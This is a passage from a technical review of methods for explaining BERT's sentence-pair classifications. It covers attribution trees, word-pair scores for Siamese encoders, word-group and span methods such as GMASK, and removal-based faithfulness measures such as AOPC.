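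In an MNLI example that the model labelled a contradiction, one head had large raw attention weights between SEP and many other tokens, but these connections had small attributions. The strongest attributions linked "don't" in the first text to "I know" in the second. Unlike the raw weights, this link gives the reader a plausible reason for the label.

#### Testing the scores by removing heads

Hao and colleagues tested whether the scores identified parts of the model that mattered. When they removed the two heads with the highest attributions from every layer, accuracy fell sharply. When they kept only those two, accuracy was nearly 97%. This figure overstates how well the reduced model would work in practice, because the ranking used the correct labels. Still, choosing which heads to remove by their average attention weights affected accuracy much less, so the attributions contain information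 that the weights lack.

A second test ranked all 144 heads once, without using the label of the example being classified. Each head's score was its largest attribution in an example, averaged over 200 held-out examples. With 10% of the heads left, the model reached about 60% accuracy on MNLI, compared with about 40% when an existing gradient-based method ranked the heads. Guessing among three balanced labels would give about 33%.

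The important heads were similar in MNLI, MRPC and RTE (a smaller entailment dataset) but different in the sentiment dataset SST-2. This suggests that BERT uses some of the same heads for different tasks that compare two texts. The result is weaker evidence about individual word links, since a head can matter to a prediction even if the method ranks that head's connections wrongly.

#### The attribution tree

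One prediction produces 144 tables of attributions, far too many to read. Hao and colleagues condense them into a tree in four steps:

1. Add up the tables of the 12 heads in each layer.
2. In every layer below the last, keep only connections whose score exceeds 40% of the layer's highest score.
3. Start from the token with the largest total attribution, not counting its connections to itself, and work down through the layers, adding connections that lead to tokens not yet in the tree.
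4. Connect the tokens in the tree to CLS, from which the model makes its prediction.

In an MNLI pair that BERT labelled an entailment, BERT first gathered information within each sentence, at "supplement" in one and "extra" in the other. At the position of "supplement", it then combined that word's sentence with "add something extra" from the other. Across MNLI, the connections in the trees were mostly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. Hao and colleagues concluded that BERT tends to process each sentence separately before matching the two.

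The trees are easier to read than the tables, but they link positions rather than input words. Because attention mixes information across positions, a strong link between "don't" and "know" in an upper layer may depend partly on other words. Links in the lowest layers correspond more closely to the words themselves, but much of the matching between sentences seems to happen in higher layers.

#### Using the links to mislead the model

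In a final experiment, Hao and colleagues extracted the strongest links from 3,000 inputs and inserted the linked words into other examples as triggers. In one contradictory MNLI pair, the links "floods"–"ice" and "Iowa"–"Florida" contributed most to the label. Adding these four words to neutral and entailed pairs changed the predictions to contradiction. The table shows the accuracy for each class before and after inserting its most effective trigger.

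| Dataset and correct label | Original accuracy | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, entailment | 82.9% | 0.8% |
| MNLI, neutral | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| MNLI, contradiction | 84.9% | 34.2% |
| RTE, entailment | 72.6% | 9.6% |
| RTE, not entailment | 65.7% | 59.5% |
| MRPC, same meaning | 90.3% | 29.4% |
| MRPC, different meaning | 72.9% | 51.9% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the large falls for entailment to the models' heavy reliance on matching words. That is plausible, but the experiment overstates the number of mistakes. The trigger for MNLI entailment was the words "with" and "math". A hypothesis that gains the word "math" may no longer follow from its premise, in which case the model is right to change its answer. Random insertions of the same length would show how much of the fall is due to the links rather than to adding any new word.

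### Pair scores for Siamese encoders

Pair scores are easier to derive for a Siamese encoder, because the two sentences meet only in the final comparison. If the similarity score is the dot product of the sentence vectors *u* and *v*, it is a sum of 768 products, *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*₇₆₈*v*₇₆₈. A single-sentence method can divide each number *u*ₖ among the words of one sentence and each *v*ₖ among the words of the other. The score for a word pair is then

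score(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *s*ₖ(*i*) · *t*ₖ(*j*)

where *s*ₖ(*i*) is word *i*'s share of *u*ₖ and *t*ₖ(*j*) is word *j*'s share of *v*ₖ. With only two numbers per vector, suppose "guitar" has shares of 0.5 and 0.2 and "banjo" has shares of 0.4 and −0.5. Their pair score is 0.5 · 0.4 − 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. The result for all words is a table with one row per word of the first sentence and one column per word of the second.

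#### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, compute the shares with integrated gradients. Their derivation begins with the four-term formula, but applies it to whole sentences *a* and *b* and a reference input *r*:

*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *r*) − *f*(*r*, *b*) + *f*(*r*, *r*) = Σᵢⱼ score(*i*, *j*)

The method is named after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each number in a sentence vector with respect to each number in the input. Averaging this table along the path from the reference input to the sentence gives the integrated Jacobian.

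For the product *xy*, with *x* in one sentence and *y* in the other, integrated Jacobians give the pair a score of 1, whereas Integrated Hessians give it 1/4. Integrated Jacobians use a separate path from the reference input for each sentence, so all of the output counts as interaction, as in the four-term formula.

Möller and colleagues note that the left side of the equation is meaningful for any model with two inputs. For a joint encoder, it offers a quick check before one computes any word-pair scores. Four forward passes (with both sentences, only the premise, only the hypothesis, and neither) show how much of a logit depends on the two sentences together. In the invented example, the result is 2 out of 4. For a model that ignores the premise, the result is 0, so any scores for word pairs across the sentences must cancel out if they are to add up to it.

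For the pair scores to add up to the similarity, the other three terms must be zero. Möller and colleagues achieve this by subtracting the vector of the reference input, a row of padding tokens, from every sentence vector. They also replace the usual cosine similarity with the dot product, because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the model's output, so an existing Siamese encoder needs further fine-tuning before the method can explain it. The best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings when its sentence vectors were compared by cosine, against 87.6 for its standard version.

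Accuracy also depends on which layer the score is attributed to. In the best model, which used the MPNet encoder, attributing scores to the vectors in layer 9 took only 50 steps to reach a small error. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps, and for lower layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. For this model, explanations that take a practical number of steps therefore refer to positions in upper layers, and they have the same mixing problem as the attribution trees. A model based on RoBERTa had smaller errors, averaging 0.01 even for the input tokens.

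In one example, the table for layer 9 linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. On average, the 5% of token pairs with the largest scores added up to 77% of the similarity, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. Showing only the strongest links may therefore look convincing but explain the similarity score poorly.

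#### BiLRP

BiLRP uses the same formula but computes the shares with relevance propagation. Vasileiou and Eberle used the conservation rules for attention and normalisation, and their noun-matching test supported the method. These rules change only the backward pass, so BiLRP works on existing models without further fine-tuning. It needs one backward pass for each number in each sentence vector, or 1,536 for a pair, which took about two minutes on an older graphics card. Shares computed for one sentence can be reused in other pairs that contain it.

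The scores do not add up exactly to the similarity because some of the output comes from constants in the network that are not tied to any word. BiLRP's rules also hold attention weights constant, so the scores leave out any effect a word has by directing attention to another word in its sentence.

Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to the 1,379 test pairs of a sentence-similarity benchmark and summed the scores by part of speech. In Sentence-BERT, which predicted human ratings best, noun-noun, noun-verb, and noun-SEP pairs contributed most. In a BERT model that averaged its token vectors and was not fine-tuned for similarity, the pair of SEP tokens contributed most. This match does not depend on the sentences' meaning, which may help explain why that model's rank correlation with human ratings was only 47, compared with 85 for Sentence-BERT.

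On biomedical texts, both models relied largely on repeated or closely related words, such as "leukemia" in both sentences. Both were fairly accurate for very similar pairs but overestimated the similarity of dissimilar ones. Their reliance on matching words may explain this, since such words are good evidence when two texts agree but don't show a negation or a changed detail. PAWS exposed the same weakness in paraphrase models.

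These findings concern similarity scores, not NLI labels. The Sentence-BERT classifier for NLI also uses the absolute differences |*u* − *v*|, which do not split into products of contributions from one word in each sentence, so neither integrated Jacobians nor BiLRP can explain its labels without modification.

#### A simpler alternative

Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, proposed a cheaper method, BTI, for comparing paragraphs. It gives each word an importance score based on gradient times input, matches it with the word in the other paragraph that has the most similar vector, and computes

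score(*i*, *j*) = importance(*i*) · importance(*j*) · cosine similarity(*i*, *j*)

BTI needs only one backward pass per paragraph, but its formula does not measure interactions between words. Two words that are important for separate reasons and have similar vectors will get a high score even if their match contributed nothing to the similarity of the paragraphs. BTI also discards negative products of gradient and input, so it cannot show which words made the paragraphs less similar. For the running pair, it would probably link "guitar" with "banjo" because the words are related, but it could not show whether the model treated them as a match or a mismatch.

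## Grouping words and phrases across the two sentences

A cross-sentence score covers one word from each sentence, such as "guitar" and "banjo", but the reason for a label often involves more words. In "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "a man playing banjo on the floor", the contradiction could come from "electric guitar" and "banjo" or from "on stage" and "on the floor". A table of cross-sentence scores has 56 entries for this pair, and a reader would have to combine several of them to recover these phrases. Grouping methods return the phrases or sets of words directly.

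*ExSum* (2022) gives another reason to look beyond single words. It tries to summarise a model's behaviour on QQP with simple rules. One rule is that words occurring in both questions have LIME scores within a certain range. That range had to be much wider for predicted paraphrases (width parameter 0.18) than for predicted non-paraphrases (0.07). A matching word's score therefore depends heavily on the rest of the pair, as expected if the model compares the two questions.

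The computation required is a weaker reason, at least for short sentences. For two ten-word sentences, about the average length in e-SNLI, scoring all 100 cross-sentence word pairs with the other words present takes only 121 model calls.

### How GMASK forms groups

GMASK (Group Masks) searches for a few words from both sentences that preserve the model's prediction when everything else is blank. Chen, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*.

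1. Learn a separate mask value for each word with a simpler method, IMASK, and keep the ten words with the highest values.
2. Count how many of the ten come from each sentence and use the smaller number as the number of groups, *t*. With six words from the premise and four from the hypothesis, there are four groups.
3. Give each word *w* a probability *φ*(*w*, *g*) of belonging to group *g*, and each group an importance *ψ*(*g*). A word's probabilities add up to 1, as do the importances, and all of them start at 1/*t*.
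4. Draw a group for each word, then draw one group to keep. Multiply the vectors of all words outside that group by zero.
5. Run the model on the masked pair and adjust the probabilities to reduce the loss below. Use 100 to 1,000 samples and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

loss = cross-entropy − 10 · (*H*(premise) + *H*(hypothesis)) + *H*(importance)

The cross-entropy is small when the masked pair gets the same label as the full pair. *H* is entropy, which is high for an even distribution and low for a concentrated one. The second term therefore rewards spreading each sentence's words evenly over the groups, so that every group gets words from both sentences. The third term concentrates the importance on one or a few groups. Training uses a smooth approximation of the random draws because they have no gradient.

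A word's final score is the probability that the mask keeps it:

score(*w*) = Σ_g *φ*(*w*, *g*) · *ψ*(*g*)

Suppose there are three groups with importances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If "banjo" belongs to them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.59. If "man" belongs to them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its score is 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.19. "Banjo" ranks higher because it is much more likely to belong to the most important group.

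### GMASK's results on BERT

Chen and colleagues tested GMASK on BERT-base against four methods that score words individually: LIME; L2X, which trains a second network to pick out informative words; IBA, which adds noise to find out which information the prediction depends on; and IMASK, which is GMASK's first step used by itself. The table gives AOPC scores, where higher is better. AOPC is the average fall in the predicted label's probability as the ten top-ranked words are removed one at a time.

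| Dataset | GMASK | IMASK | IBA | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
| Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.119 | 0.153 |
| QQP | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

GMASK came first on all four datasets, but its lead over L2X on e-SNLI was only 0.009. On the three paraphrase sets, it led the next best method by 0.037 to 0.077. Two of these sets, Quora and QQP, are different splits of questions from the same website, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

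GMASK did better on e-SNLI in a second test, which compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important first. It scored 0.576, against 0.369 for IMASK, and its lead was larger on the paraphrase datasets. When the model received only GMASK's top four words, it kept its original label for about 80% of pairs, except on MRPC, where sentences are about twice as long.

In one Quora example, BERT correctly judged "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?" to be paraphrases. Only GMASK had both "horned" and "horns" among its top four words, while IBA and IMASK both included a question mark. Chen and colleagues count the question mark against those methods, but that is a judgement about plausibility to human readers, and BERT may well have used the question mark in its prediction.

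### How much the tests prove

An average e-SNLI pair has about 20 words, so removing ten takes away half of the input. Removing words in almost any order would probably lower the probability a good deal, as deleting random words did in Delaunay's tests on other models. The tables for GMASK include no random ranking, so we can't tell from them how much of the 0.319 is due to choosing the right words.

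The results for a second, smaller network show why that matters. On MRPC, this network kept its original label extremely often, whichever method chose the remaining words. It was only 68.3% accurate, about what it would achieve by calling every pair a paraphrase. A model that gives nearly every pair the same label will keep that label even when the remaining words are chosen at random.

Chen and colleagues take GMASK's lead on BERT as a sign that BERT relies on correlations between words. The AOPC test can't establish this because it uses only the final word scores, not the groups. GMASK also chooses its words from the ten that IMASK selected, so once all ten are removed, the two methods should have removed the same words, unless separate runs of IMASK selected different ones. Most of GMASK's advantage over IMASK must then come from how it ranks those ten words.

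Grouping may have improved this order, but the extra training may have as well. GMASK took about 43 seconds per pair on BERT, compared with 0.6 seconds for IMASK and 13 for LIME. A fairer control would give ungrouped masks the same ten words and training time as GMASK. The runtimes also weaken the case for GMASK as a faster substitute for pair scores, which need 121 model calls, far fewer than GMASK's training can require.

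### Words in one group need not interact

GMASK can put "guitar" and "banjo" in the same group even if the model never compares them. The invented model described earlier adds 2 to the contradiction logit for each instrument word, so keeping both words gives a higher logit, and therefore a lower loss, than keeping one. A shared group therefore shows that the words are useful together, which is also true of words with separate effects.

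The even spread also makes the unimportant groups less reliable. If five of the ten preselected words come from each sentence, there are five groups, with an average of one word from each sentence. "Guitar" and "banjo" may form one group, but the other eight words also have to be assigned to groups. GMASK rarely draws the unimportant groups, so training provides little evidence about which words belong in them, and only the most important groups are worth showing to a reader.

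An exactly even spread also fixes the average score in each sentence. Averaged over the preselected premise words, the membership probability of every group is then 1/*t*, so the average score is

(1/*t*) · Σ_g *ψ*(*g*) = 1/*t*

The same is true of the hypothesis words. For the shortcut model that ignores the premise and reacts to "banjo", a faithful explanation would give the premise words scores of zero, but GMASK would give them the same average score as the hypothesis words. If IMASK selected only one premise word, there would be a single group and all ten words would score 1. Real scores can deviate from this because the loss encourages an even spread without strictly enforcing it. Blanking the premise is still a much better test for such a shortcut.

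### Pairs of phrases from attention weights

The words in a GMASK group can come from anywhere in the two sentences, so they may not form a phrase. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) proposed a five-step method that returns pairs of spans, one from each sentence. A span is a run of adjacent words with a meaning of its own.

1. Choose one attention head in the last layer.
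2. Keep only its attention weights between tokens in different sentences. They form a network in which the tokens are points and the weights are connections.
3. Divide the tokens into communities, meaning groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them.
4. Join neighbouring tokens in a community into spans, then combine the spans from the first sentence with those from the second.
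5. Rank each span pair by the sum of the attention weights between its tokens.

The third step uses the Louvain algorithm, which researchers also apply to large social and biological networks. Every token starts as its own community. The algorithm then moves tokens into neighbouring communities as long as this increases modularity, which compares the weight inside the communities with the weight one would expect if connections were random:

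*Q* = Σ_c [inside(*c*) / *m* − out(*c*) · in(*c*) / *m*²]

Here *m* is the total weight of all edges in the network, and inside(*c*) is the weight of the edges between members of community *c*. The terms out(*c*) and in(*c*) are the total weights of the edges leaving and reaching those members, including edges between members.

Suppose the chosen head has weights of 0.30 in each direction between "guitar" and "banjo", and 0.15 in each direction between the two occurrences of "man". The other weights are 0.05 from "guitar" to the hypothesis's "man" and 0.05 from the premise's "man" to "banjo". The total is 1. The community of "guitar" and "banjo" contributes 0.60 − 0.65 · 0.65 = 0.1775, and the community of the two "man" tokens contributes 0.30 − 0.35 · 0.35 = 0.1775, so the modularity is 0.355. Putting all four tokens in one community would give 1 − 1 · 1 = 0, so the algorithm selects the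 two pairs. "Guitar" and "banjo" then rank first with a score of 0.60.

#### Sufficient but not comprehensive

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on SNLI and FEVER, using BERT and RoBERTa models. They compared its top three span pairs with two kinds of random explanation. One took random phrases from both texts, and the other combined a random phrase with a span that human annotators had marked as relevant.

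When the models received only the Louvain spans, they kept their original labels significantly more often than with either kind of random explanation, and the probability of the predicted label fell slightly less. Removing the random phrases, however, lowered the probability much more than removing the Louvain spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the explanations are often sufficient but not always comprehensive, and described their success as modest.

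Redundant evidence can explain part of this. In the earlier pair with two conflicts, "guitar" and "banjo" would be enough for a contradiction, but removing them would leave the conflict between "man" and "woman". But redundancy can't explain why random phrases did better, because removing them also leaves evidence behind. Removing random phrases may damage a sentence more, lowering the probability because the input no longer makes sense. The second kind of random explanation also had an advantage, because half of it came from a human annotator.

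The choice of attention weights is probably a more basic problem. The classifier uses only the CLS vector, and the only last-layer attention weights that affect this vector are those from the CLS position. Attention from "guitar" to "banjo" in that layer affects only the vector at "guitar", so changing this weight would not change the prediction. The weight may resemble weights in lower layers that do matter, but the method doesn't test this.

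Selecting the head is also difficult. One of the two versions divides the CLS vector into 12 blocks of 64 numbers and treats each block as the output of one head. It then chooses the block with the highest value of

Σᵢ sign(*c*ᵢ) · *w*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ are the numbers in the block and *w*ᵢ the classifier's weights for the predicted label. The formula ignores the size of *c*ᵢ. With a block of (0.1, −2) and weights of (1, 0.6), it gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although the block actually contributes 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1 to the logit. BERT also mixes the heads' outputs before adding them to the vector, so a block doesn't belong to one head in the first place. The other version learns a weight for each block, which takes the sizes into account but still assumes that blocks correspond to heads.

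Ray Choudhury and colleagues published seven top-ranked span pairs from SNLI and judged four of them correct. The correct ones include "One tan girl" with "a boy" for a contradiction and "ocean waves" with "beach" for an entailment. They rejected "feeling" with "is", "while" with "watches", and "hand" with "together". The last pair, from "A couple walk hand in hand down a street" and "A couple is walking together", seems closer to part of a good explanation, since "hand in hand" suggests "together". The method doesn't force spans to end at phrase boundaries, and it doesn't label the relation between two spans as a match or a conflict.

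Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that the grouping step can use a network built from token interaction scores other than attention weights. The four-term interactions from the previous section would be a natural choice because they at least measure effects on the output. This form of modularity needs positive weights, so one would have to group positive and negative interactions separately.

### An explainer trained to tag words

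Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT to score each token for its role in the comparison, which GMASK and the Louvain method do not identify. The three roles are "match", for information that both sentences share; "conflict", for words that make the hypothesis false; and "mismatch", for hypothesis words that the premise does not support. If the premise is about enjoying a conversation and the hypothesis is "I liked talking to you about sports", then "about sports" is a mismatch.

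Training needs no human highlights. For each sentence pair, the procedure creates 20 variants by deleting a short run of adjacent tokens at a random place. For the conflict tag, it selects the variant with the largest drop in the probability of contradiction, after subtracting 0.1 for each deleted token beyond the third. If the adjusted drop is large enough, the deleted tokens become the training labels for "conflict". Labels for the other two tags are chosen in the same way, using the probabilities of entailment and neutral. Three small layers on top of BERT's final token vectors learn to predict these labels, while BERT continues to train on NLI.

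The additional task hardly changed accuracy on MNLI, which was 84.5% with it and 84.4% without it. It increased training time from 21 to 33 hours on one graphics card, but explaining a new pair takes one forward pass, compared with 5,000 for LIME in the same experiments.

Kim and colleagues had annotators tag MNLI pairs and tested the explainer on 600 pairs for each tag. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the top-ranked word had the correct tag. Saliency is the magnitude of the gradient.

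| Method | Conflict | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 28.9% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| LIME | 63.7% | 90.5% | 73.5% |
| Saliency | 70.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Trained explainer | 75.0% | 96.5% | 81.7% |

For conflicts, saliency did slightly better than the trained explainer when the measure covered the whole ranking (mean average precision of 0.733 against 0.723). On e-SNLI, the explainer agreed with human highlights better than LIME. In the hypothesis, it found every highlighted word but also marked slightly more unhighlighted words than LIME did. These comparisons measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues deleted words from 2,000 contradictory pairs in order of the explainer's conflict scores. Accuracy fell much faster than with the other rankings, including a random one. However, the test resembles the explainer's training, so it favours the explainer.

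Kim and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model on the same deletion labels, without training it on NLI. It found the top match word as well as the joint model did (96.5%), but did worse on conflicts (62.5%) and mismatches (78.3%). The separate model never receives the classifier's internal vectors, so it can only learn which words usually matter in pairs of that kind. The joint explainer could be doing the same for matches. If BERT relied on an unusual word in one pair, a trained explainer might still mark the usual ones.

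The tags also don't show which words belong together. In a pair with two conflicts, "man", "woman", "guitar" and "banjo" would all get high conflict scores, but nothing would connect "man" to "woman" or "guitar" to "banjo". Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could group tokens that refer to the same entity or action.

### Building the groups into the model

In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022) used BERT to classify the hypothesis span by span, instead of explaining a finished classifier. Their method, SLR-NLI, splits the hypothesis after each noun phrase, so the hypothesis in the running example becomes "A man" and "is playing a banjo". BERT receives the whole premise and one span at a time, with the rest of the hypothesis masked, and classifies the span as contradicting the premise or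 neutral. It also classifies some longer spans made of several neighbouring ones.

Fixed rules then determine the label. If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction. If none does but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral. Otherwise, it is entailment. The same rules allow training without span labels. For example, an entailed hypothesis must not contain neutral or contradictory spans.

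On SNLI, this model reached 90.33% accuracy, compared with 90.77% for ordinary BERT. Stacey and colleagues evaluated the span decisions by checking whether the model gave spans containing all the words highlighted in e-SNLI the same label as the whole pair. It did in 84.75% of cases. The model tended to rely on long spans, and hiding these in 10% of training examples raised this rate to 87.91% without improving accuracy on whole pairs.

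SLR-NLI's advantage over GMASK and the Louvain method is that its spans determine the label by definition. If it marks only "is playing a banjo" as contradictory, then that span alone produced the contradiction, and no removal test is needed to confirm it. But the explanation applies only to SLR-NLI and can't show how an existing BERT classifier reached its predictions.

The model's decision about each span is as opaque as any other BERT prediction. Stacey and colleagues found that the model could label "a man" a contradiction when the premise mentioned a girl and "another person", which may point to a gender bias. The method also doesn't divide the premise into spans, so it can't show which premise words a hypothesis span conflicts with, or whether the premise affected the prediction at all. Finding that out would still require editing the premise, for example by changing "guitar" to "banjo".

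## Testing faithfulness by removing words

If BERT relied on "guitar" and "banjo", removing these words should change its prediction, and keeping only these words should preserve it. Most tests of faithfulness check one of these two expectations. They need neither human highlights nor access to the model's internals, so they work with any classifier and any method that ranks words. Their main weakness is that the model may behave differently on sentences with missing words than on ordinary ones.

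### The measures on one example

Suppose BERT gives the running pair a 0.95 probability of contradiction, and an attribution method ranks "banjo" first and "guitar" second. Removing "banjo" lowers the probability to 0.55, and removing "guitar" as well lowers it to 0.35. To keep the example small, the only other words the test may remove are the two occurrences of "man". Removing both of these but keeping the instruments lowers the probability to 0.90.

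The two basic measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who defined them for *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with human highlights. Let *p* be the probability of the predicted label, *x* the full pair and *r* the words that the explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both scores can be negative, because removing words sometimes raises the model's confidence.

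Both scores depend on how many words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of words that annotators had highlighted in the dataset. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also averaged the scores over several cut-offs, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If the test removes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to *K*,

AOPC = 1/(*K* + 1) · Σₖ [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without the top *k* words)]

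In the example, the two falls are 0.40 and 0.60, so the AOPC is 1.00/3 = 0.33.

Post-hoc accuracy is similar to sufficiency but coarser. It is the share of pairs that keep their original label when the model receives only the top *v* words. The running pair counts as a success for *v* = 2 because contradiction still has a probability of 0.90. It would also count if contradiction had a probability of 0.36 and the other two labels had 0.32 each, although the three labels would then be almost equally likely.

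The degradation score compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important words first. Suppose the probabilities in the example are as follows.

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Least important first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The score first rescales each probability so that the full pair gets 1 and the empty pair gets 0:

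*S* = [*p*(remaining words) − *p*(no words)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(no words)]

The score is the area between the two rescaled curves. In the middle columns, the rows differ by 0.40, 0.55 and 0.15. Dividing these differences by 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 gives 0.67, 0.92 and 0.25, and the area is a quarter of their sum, 0.46. In practice, *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* averages the probabilities over all test pairs before rescaling them.

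### Why published scores are hard to compare

Papers differ on whether a high sufficiency score is good. ERASER's score is a loss of probability, so lower is better. Higher is better in papers that measure the same property by the probability or accuracy that remains.

Papers also use the names of these tests inconsistently. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, call their test a sufficiency estimate, although it removes the highest-ranked words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, swap the two definitions in their text, although their formulas follow ERASER. Readers therefore need to check each paper's formula before comparing numbers.

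The size of an AOPC score depends on details that a results table rarely shows, such as the divisor. Dividing by *K* + 1 includes the pair with no words removed, where the fall is zero. Dividing by *K* instead would raise the example's score from 0.33 to 0.50. With ten removals the difference is smaller, and GMASK's 0.319 on e-SNLI would become 0.351.

The removal steps also vary. GMASK's tests removed one to ten words, while DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a pair of 20 tokens, these shares are 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens, so the first step removes either nothing or the same token as the second, depending on rounding. AOPC scores from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same dataset.

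Removing almost any words lowers the probability, which is a more serious problem and also affected GMASK's results. If removing two random words from the running pair lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 on average, only 0.40 of the 0.60 drop would be due to the ranking. Every removal test therefore needs to be compared with a random ranking on the same model and data.

The degradation score includes such a control. A random order is still random when reversed, so its two curves coincide on average and its expected score is zero. In the GMASK tests on MRPC, L2X, one of the other methods, had an AOPC of 0.083 but a degradation score of −0.003. Its ranking was apparently no better than chance, and its AOPC mostly reflects the damage from removing words.

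However, if the model gives the same label to an empty pair with nearly the same probability as to the full pair, the divisor in the rescaling is close to zero and the score becomes very large. This is probably why scores for a smaller network on MRPC reached 2.79, although the rescaled curves should normally lie between 0 and 1.

### Results on natural language inference

DeYoung and colleagues tested three rankings on a classifier that passed BERT's output through an LSTM. The table shows AOPC versions of both measures for e-SNLI and FEVER. The random scores are averages over ten runs.

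| Ranking | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness (high is good) | e-SNLI, sufficiency (low is good) | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME was clearly the best of the three on both datasets. Attention was only slightly more comprehensive than a random ranking, and on e-SNLI its top words preserved the prediction less well than random words did. The random row shows that the gradient's sufficiency of 0.472 is hardly better than chance.

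There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. LIME learns its scores from inputs with words removed, so a test that removes words is close to what LIME optimises. The classifier also had an F1 score of 0.96 on e-SNLI, while other BERT models reach an accuracy of about 90%, so its data or task may have differed from the usual ones.

Atanasova and colleagues ran a larger comparison a year later. They fine-tuned BERT-base on e-SNLI with five random seeds. They then replaced from 0% to 100% of the tokens with the mask token in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and computed the F1 score at each step. Their measure is the area under the resulting curve. The paper's formula uses the drop in performance, which would make higher scores better. But lower scores are better in the results table, so the numbers there must be areas under the F1 curve itself.

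The size of the numbers is consistent with this interpretation. F1 starts at about 89, and a model that gives every pair the same label has an F1 of about 17 on three balanced classes. If F1 fell in a straight line from 89 to 17, the area under the curve would be 53.

| Method on BERT, e-SNLI | Area (low is good) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, vector length | 37.05 | 2.29 |
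| Saliency, average | 37.98 | 2.18 |
| Saliency, vector length | 38.01 | 2.19 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 10.8 |
| Leave-one-out with zero vectors | 55.24 | 3.77 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.05 | 0.71 |
| Random | 56.05 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input, average | 56.98 | 1.89 |

Gradient times input ranked first when a token's 768 scores were combined by taking their vector length, and last when they were averaged. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because saliency did equally well with both methods.

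The sign of the scores is a more likely cause. Saliency normally uses the length of the gradient, which is never negative, whereas an average of gradient times input can be positive or negative. Correct signs should help in this test, because removing evidence for the label lowers performance faster than removing evidence against it. The signs were therefore probably unreliable, which makes any heat map that uses them to show which words opposed a label less trustworthy.

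The Shapley result deserves little weight. It matches the random result to the last digit, including the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error. It also conflicts with Delaunay's tests on e-SNLI, where Shapley-based scores did far better than a random ranking, although those tests used Qwen-based models.

The two studies disagree about LIME and gradient methods. DeYoung and colleagues found LIME far ahead, while Atanasova and colleagues found gradient methods ahead and LIME very unstable from one trained model to the next. Their tests differ in several ways that could explain this. DeYoung and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted label and stopped at half the tokens, while Atanasova and colleagues measured F1 against the correct labels and continued until no words were left. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible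 conclusions about which method is most faithful, so a ranking from one such test should not be the basis for choosing a method.

#### Later tests of the measures themselves

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by their running time and their "diagnosticity", which is how reliably a measure scores a relatively faithful explanation above a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on both. This supports using them to reject poor explanations. But distinguishing faithful explanations from random ones is a low standard, and it doesn't show that the measures can rank several reasonable methods correctly.

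Kamp and colleagues tested the measures on a case where they should have detected a faulty method. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and both models performed at chance. In BERT, a plain gradient method still strongly favoured tokens at certain positions. But sufficiency and comprehensiveness were between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six methods, and the gradient method did not stand out.

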